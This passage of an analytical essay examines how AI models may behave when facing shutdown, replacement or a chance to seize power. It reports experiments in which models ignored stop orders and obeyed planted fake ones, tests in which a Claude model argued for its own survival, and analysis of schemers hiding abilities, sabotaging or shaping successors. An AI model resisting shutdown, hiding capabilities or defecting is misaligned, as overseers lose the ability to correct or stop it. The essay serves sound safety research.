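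They also ran the problems without any way to check the order, and separately planted fake orders to stop in files that the agent read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the higher rates:

| Model | Did not stop, could check the order | Did not stop, could not check | Fake orders obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
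| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the shutdown orders it couldn't check but none of those it could, and it obeyed only one fake order. Much of what looks like resistance to shutdown therefore seems to be doubt about who is giving the order, and that doubt can be sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the first two columns, but it also obeyed most of the fake orders.

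Doubt about whether the order was genuine doesn't explain every case of non-compliance. On the real conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that it was. These were still less than 1% of all responses on those conversations, and the scoring inflates the figure slightly, because in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses the model agreed to stop but picked the option for a delay.

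Models gave different reasons in different settings. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common was that the order seemed suspicious, in 39% of the non-compliant responses. On the real conversations, the most common was that the task came first, in 26%, and in another 8% the model wanted to finish something almost done. Some models treated the budget warning as a deadline, although it was an order to stop immediately. Kimi K3 wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". When models couldn't check the order, this warning produced the most non-compliance on both sets of problems, 21% and 31%. When they could check, telling them the task was cancelled produced the least in all three settings. Agents seem to drop work readily when they learn it will not be used, much as an owner stops repairing a station that is about to be scrapped.

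The timing of the order had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench Verified, which had the lower rates, non-compliance rose from 0.3% at the start of a recording to 1.2% at the end, partly because more models claimed to be nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance peaked around the middle and was lower at the end. A model's last period would have begun only when the order arrived, so the timing measures how much work the model had already done, not how close it knew the end to be.

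Biyani and colleagues designed their method partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. They argue that earlier experiments, including one by Lynch and colleagues in 2025, are useful but may not carry over to other settings, and that published scenarios can end up in training data. Outside judges found the scenarios built from real conversations significantly harder to recognise as tests than those built from standard problems. But the history in each test was a recording, often of another model's work, and in the tests on standard problems the model's commands did not run, so nothing the model had started was really at risk.

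Each order also ended only a single task, without any mention of a successor or permanent retirement, so the low rates are weak evidence about how a model would respond to being replaced or permanently shut down. The experiment also did not measure how well an agent works in its remaining time after it accepts that it must stop.

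## What this predicts for AI systems facing replacement, shutdown or a decisive opportunity

People near the end of a job or a contract tend to behave a little worse, and seldom as badly as backward induction predicts. The argument that AI systems will do much worse has four premises:

1. An AI system behaves well because it gains from later dealings with the people it works for.
2. Replacement, shutdown or a decisive opportunity (a chance to gain so much by one defection that later punishment no longer matters) removes that gain.
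3. The system could get something it wants by defecting first.
4. Nothing else restrains it.

If all four hold, the system defects. In the human record each of them is only partly true.

Many people keep behaving well when their later dealings no longer depend on it. Absence at the Italian bank rose by less than two days a year after probation, and about 40% of the players in the month-long experiment never defected first. It's harder to judge whether AI systems would do the same, because language models are trained rather than paid to behave well. Their developers can't easily tell whether a model learned to be honest or learned that honesty keeps it in service.

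People also usually have something left to gain or lose when a job or contract ends. Retired executives want board seats, and a court can convict a mayor after she leaves office.

People with no future to protect still need a reason to behave badly. State legislators hardly changed their votes in their final terms, apparently because they had been voting as they wanted all along, whereas some governors changed their budgets because they had been hiding their views. A model whose aims match its developers' would gain nothing by defecting at the end, but one that had been hiding its aims might gain a lot. The argument depends heavily on which kind of model the developers have, and good conduct beforehand doesn't settle this, because both kinds would have behaved well.

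Operators also restrain an agent by choosing which tools and accounts it can use. This limits a purchasing agent more than it limits an agent that writes the company's security software.

### How large the temptation has to be

Suppose an agent buys parts for a factory and deals with the owner once a day. The agent earns 3 from each dealing while it is honest and 1 after the owner has caught it cheating. After each dealing there is a 1 in 180 chance that the owner replaces the agent, and after that it earns nothing.

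The agent can expect 179 more dealings after today's. If it stays honest, it can expect 3 × 180, or 540. If it cheats once and gains T, it can expect T + 179. Cooperation therefore pays until a single defection is worth more than 361, about 120 times the ordinary value of a dealing. With a chance h of replacement after each dealing, the threshold is 1 + 2/h:

| Chance of replacement after each dealing | Further dealings expected | Cheating pays above |
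|---|---|---|
| 1 in 180 | 179 | 361 |
| 1 in 60 | 59 | 121 |
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 21 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Certain | 0 | 3 |

An agent with only small temptations would stay honest almost to the end. One that can move the company's money might not.

The example treats the agent as a single player with a memory, but a company runs many copies of a model at once, and many of them start each task with no memory of earlier tasks. If a copy cares only about its own task, it is always in the bottom row. If it cares about what happens to every copy, it could lose millions of later dealings over one discovered fraud, and the threshold would be enormous. Researchers don't know which of these descriptions fits, if either does.

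### Replacement

When a company replaces a model, the organization carries on, as it does when a chief executive retires. The successor and the staff inherit whatever the old model left behind, including any hidden flaws in the code it wrote.

The dates are public. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice and lists past retirements. In the table, service life runs from the date in the model's name:

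| Model | Service life | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (scheduled) | 14 months | 61 days |

OpenAI and Google publish retirement dates too. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists the original GPT-5 family for retirement on 11 December 2026. A model can't have learned its own retirement date in training if the company chose the date later, but it may well have learned that similar models last a year or two.

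Executives' conduct seems to depend more on when they can sell their shares than on when they retire. If AI systems resemble executives in this, a system's conduct should worsen once that conduct no longer affects the system's goals, which could happen months before its retirement date or never. If the company hasn't yet decided whether to replace a model, the model is more like an athlete in the last year of a contract, with a reason to do well on whatever the company measures.

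A model's response to being replaced may depend on what replaces it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, especially when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it did things that Anthropic calls misaligned. Anthropic reports these results as a warning about a class of behavior and does not claim that retiring models has caused any harm.

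A system with hidden aims would be in a weak position just before its replacement. *Making deals with early schemers*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are hostile, considers a "schemer", a model that secretly and strategically works towards its own goals. An early schemer is not capable enough to seize power and should expect better models to replace it. It keeps its influence only if a successor gains power and wants to advance the old model's goals. The successor might happen to share those goals or might reward the old model for its help, or the old model might secretly shape the successor's training. Redwood Research thinks none of these is very promising. The company's failure to give the old model the right goals is evidence that shaping a model's goals is hard, and the old model would have to do it secretly.

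### Shutdown

Shutdown is closer to a seller's exit, because no successor has to deal with the consequences and the organization itself may disappear. If an AI-run shop is going to close on Friday, the agent packing lamps on Thursday has no future customers to lose.

Some of the drop in effort among departing Airbnb hosts may have come from the hosts looking for new tenants or their cleaners looking for other work. Software agents don't have to look for new work, so this part of the effect should not carry over. But they also lack a cleaner's incentive to work well on the last day to get a good reference.

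Most AI-run shops would still have an identifiable human owner with a bank account. As long as the law holds owners responsible, the buyer of a scratched lamp can pursue them. The greater worry is an owner that is itself a company and closes too, like the project companies behind British school contracts.

A seller usually picks her own closing date, but an operator can switch an agent off without warning, in which case the agent never knows it is in its last period. Trouble can start earlier, though, if the agent can foresee what would make people switch it off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this. Suppose people gain 10 from running a highly capable AI with good aims and lose 100 from running one with bad aims, and they put the chance of bad aims at 20%. Running the AI would lose them 12 on average, so they halt any AI they know to be highly capable.

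The capable AI then gets nothing if it shows its ability. If it hides the ability, people let it continue, and it gains as long as it expects to get more from continuing than it loses by hiding. The same is true of the AI with good aims, because people would halt that one too. Hidden ability would therefore be poor evidence of bad intentions. This result depends on people being unable to tell the two kinds apart, so a reliable test of a system's aims would remove much of the reason to hide.

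### A decisive opportunity

Somebody else ends the relationship in replacement and shutdown, but a defector with a decisive opportunity can end it himself by gaining enough power that nobody can punish him. A long horizon then offers much less protection against defection.

In the purchasing example, honest work with a 1 in 180 chance of replacement is worth 540 to the agent. Suppose the agent could try to seize something it values at 10,000, but would be shut down immediately and get nothing if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 5.4%. If the chance of replacement is 1 in 10, honest work is worth only 30, and the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.3%. So an approaching replacement can make a reckless attempt worthwhile to a system that would otherwise have waited.

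No case in the field evidence closely matches a decisive opportunity. The nearest is the darknet market Evolution, whose operators took their customers' money and closed the site in a single step. But they still had to hide from the police, whereas an AI with a fully decisive opportunity would have nobody to hide from. None of the retiring executives in the studies could abolish their boards, so their mild behavior is little reassurance about an AI in that position.

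People can defect too. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and AI systems will probably face a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, though the conflict would harm both. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, so that both sides could make many small trades and each would have future gains to lose by attacking.

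This is the shadow of the future again, and it weakens if one side can win outright. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) concedes that humans could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpassed them. It also claims, more hopefully, that both sides would gain more from cooperation than from domination. If so, a capable system would have no reason to defect, even if humans could not threaten it. That assumption is optimistic, because a system that could do everything people do would have little to gain from trading with them.

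Rival developers and governments face a similar temptation. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, considers agreements to hold back from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A party that broke the agreement and ended up with an obedient system might gain so much that the agreement looks unstable. He proposes that the parties publicly agree in advance to punish a defector by more than it gained. But perhaps nobody could punish the winner. Manheim answers that the future AI system would itself know what the parties had agreed to do about the defection that created it. This relies on the system caring about the agreement, which is doubtful if the party that broke it built the system.

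### Why AI systems could behave worse than people

An AI system has no later career and no pension that a company can withdraw, and a court can't fine or imprison it. So most of the restraints on a departing manager that come from outside the relationship don't apply to an AI system.

An AI system's aims may also outlast it. A retiring executive who wants money can spend it in retirement and gains nothing from fighting over what the company does in thirty years. A system that cares about some distant outcome might treat its last weeks as its final chance to influence that outcome. But people could also promise to promote the outcome in exchange for good conduct.

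Copies of a model also reach the end together. If 1,000 human sellers each trade for a year and close at scattered times, about 19 of them are in their last week at any moment. If copies of one model run 1,000 shops and the company retires the model on a single day, all 1,000 are in their last week at once. They would probably respond alike too, so a marketplace couldn't count on most of them being honest in the way most eBay sellers seem to be. (An inspector who finds the flaw in one copy, though, has a good idea of what to look for in the others.)

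Training may matter most. Developers commonly train agents on tasks that end with a score, and nothing that happens after the score affects it. A system trained this way could learn to care only about the current task. It would then always be in a last period, so the threat of replacement would not restrain it and its conduct would not worsen as retirement approached. The evidence about human last periods would hardly be relevant to such a system, and checking each piece of its work would matter far more than managing its retirement.

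### Why they could behave better

Training can also produce habits that don't depend on future rewards. Some Claude models, for whatever reason, kept cooperating in the last of ten rounds much more often than people do. A committed cooperator doesn't need a deferred reward, such as a pension, to stay honest, and training one may be easier than finding a person who behaves this way.

AI agents also have less to gain privately. An executive who inflates the share price can buy a house with the proceeds, but an agent has no use for stolen money unless one of its aims requires it. Many of the temptations in the human studies, such as taking an extra day off or skipping an evening's cleaning, don't apply to software.

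A system may also be indifferent to its own end. Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before its retirement and found its attitude "generally neutral". Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Claude Opus 3 described itself as "at peace with my own retirement". *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay by Starlight (2026) on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, reports that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so.

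These answers are weak evidence of how the models would act. Anthropic concedes that the context of an interview and a model's trust in the company can bias its answers. The company also sees training models to view replacement more positively as part of the solution, so a calm answer may only show that the training changed how models talk. Starlight suspects that newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that harm the models. The older models' distress may likewise only show that they learned to talk about death from human writing.

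Finally, a model's retirement need not be permanent, unlike a shop's closure or a tenant farmer's death. A company that keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run it again years later.

### What Anthropic does with retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. The first reason it gave was safety, because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It calls possible harm to the models themselves the most speculative reason.

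Sonnet 3.6, the pilot case, asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then developed the procedure and published a support page. It went further with Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use Opus 3, and developers can request access. The model had asked for somewhere to share its "musings", so Anthropic publishes its essays. The company does not promise the same for other models.

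A company can withdraw a pension, but Anthropic keeps a model's weights however the model behaved, so a model loses nothing by misbehaving in its last weeks. The promise may still reduce what a model gains by resisting. Suppose a model values being able to run again at 100, and sabotage would give it a 10% chance of avoiding permanent deletion. Sabotage is then worth 10 to it. If it thinks there is already a 60% chance that Anthropic will run it again, only 40 is at stake, and sabotage is worth 4. This could matter a little for a model that wants to survive, but it does nothing about a model that wants something else.

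In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi welcomed these steps as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he wanted some continued access to old models. Anthropic replies to such requests that the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. Anima Labs disputes this, arguing that computing cost adjusts to demand and that Amazon's cloud service could host old models for customers who pay in advance for capacity. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, object to retirement altogether, arguing that it closes off options too early and is at least partly irreversible. Storing the weights addresses only part of that objection, because people get little benefit from a model they can't use, and the promise lasts only as long as the company that made it.

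### Paying an AI system to cooperate

Other proposals would make the reward depend on conduct. In Redwood Research's scheme, a company asks a possibly misaligned model for help, such as revealing security holes, admitting to sabotaging safety research, or showing how it conceals its reasoning. In return, the company donates money to a foundation that must promote the model's interests. Most of the money stays invested until people can better judge whether the model kept its word, and the model can then spend it on anything harmless. The foundation is necessary because an AI system can't own property or enforce a contract.

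The offer has to be worth more to the model than its best alternative, even after allowing for the chance that it won't be honored. If the alternative is a 1% chance of something the model values at 1,000, it is worth 10. The offer then has to be worth more than 20 if the model thinks there is an even chance that it will be honored, and more than 100 if it thinks the chance is one in ten. Redwood Research notes that a very large offer is harder to believe. It also thinks a powerful system with unlimited ambitions would probably ignore any offer, so it wants to bargain with early systems that have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

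The model has good reasons to doubt offers of payment. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have so much control over AI systems, including the ability to train false beliefs into them, that these systems are very vulnerable to deception. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that people could take the money back once they had what they wanted, and that few would object. It therefore suggests small payments that the model can check and spend at once, so that nobody can reverse them.

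There are also doubts about the model's side of a deal. People can verify an admission of past sabotage fairly easily, but not a promise not to seize power later, and the model's values might drift after it makes the promise. A deferred payment is no use to a model that cares only about the next few minutes, so the systems that training has left in a permanent last period are also the hardest to bargain with. If AI improves very quickly, there may be almost no time when a deal is both necessary and workable.

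The Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks what an AI wants in the first place. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) sharpens that question. In economics, property rights let a person gain from using an asset well. The paper argues that giving an AI "property rights" amounts to setting its reward function, the measure that training teaches it to maximize. If developers could reliably make a model value its trust fund, they could perhaps make it value honesty directly. People who favor deals reply that a model may have acquired aims its developers didn't choose, and a payment could appeal to those.

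*Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further and proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of their own weights and of the computers they need to exist. This would remove the threat of shutdown, and with it one reason to defect early. But the operator could no longer stop a system that turned out to be dangerous, which is a very serious drawback if the system's aims are still unknown.

Timing matters for any of these bargains. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals work only while both sides are unsure how things will turn out. If two parties each have an even chance of ending up with all the power, both may prefer a guaranteed half. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share, so they have to agree beforehand. Something also has to hold the winner to the agreement, which is the last-period problem again.

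### Which human remedies carry over

Deferred stakes are poorly suited to AI systems. A company can require an executive to keep her shares because it knows she wants money, but nobody can be sure that a model values what a foundation holds for it. It makes more sense for the people behind the system to hold the stake. The owner of an AI-run shop could post a bond that covers customers' claims for a year after the shop closes. This would give the owner a reason to check what the agent ships in its last week, though it would not give the agent a reason to behave.

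Inspection at handover should carry over best to AI systems, and in some ways it should work better for them than it does for school buildings. Operators can keep a full log of an agent's work and run the old and new models side by side on the same tasks during the notice period. Unlike a project company that has closed, the old model can still be questioned if the company has kept its weights. *A taxonomy of barriers* suggests asking a scheming model that has been withdrawn to review its own past actions and point out where its copies had colluded, in return for some resources later. A small offer is most likely to tempt the model at that point, because it would have no good way left to pursue its aims.

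Some defects in a model's work, like some defects in a boiler, take years to appear. A bad purchase shows up on the invoice, but subtly poor safety research might not be noticed until a later system depended on it. The old model may also be a poor inspector of its own copies' work, and a successor that shares its aims would be no better. Staff would need to have the most sensitive work inspected while the old model is still in service, by someone other than a close relative of that model.

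Keeping the end date secret is the least promising remedy. Customers need to know the date because requests to a retired model fail, and an agent with a web browser can read the same notice. A company could filter out such pages, but a model that later discovered the deception would have less reason to believe the company's offers, and deals depend on the model believing them.

An operator can still avoid creating an obvious last week without lying. He can ask every agent for handover notes each Friday, whether or not a replacement is coming, and replace the model between tasks. The old model then finishes its last task the same way as all the others, and the notes are already there for the new one.
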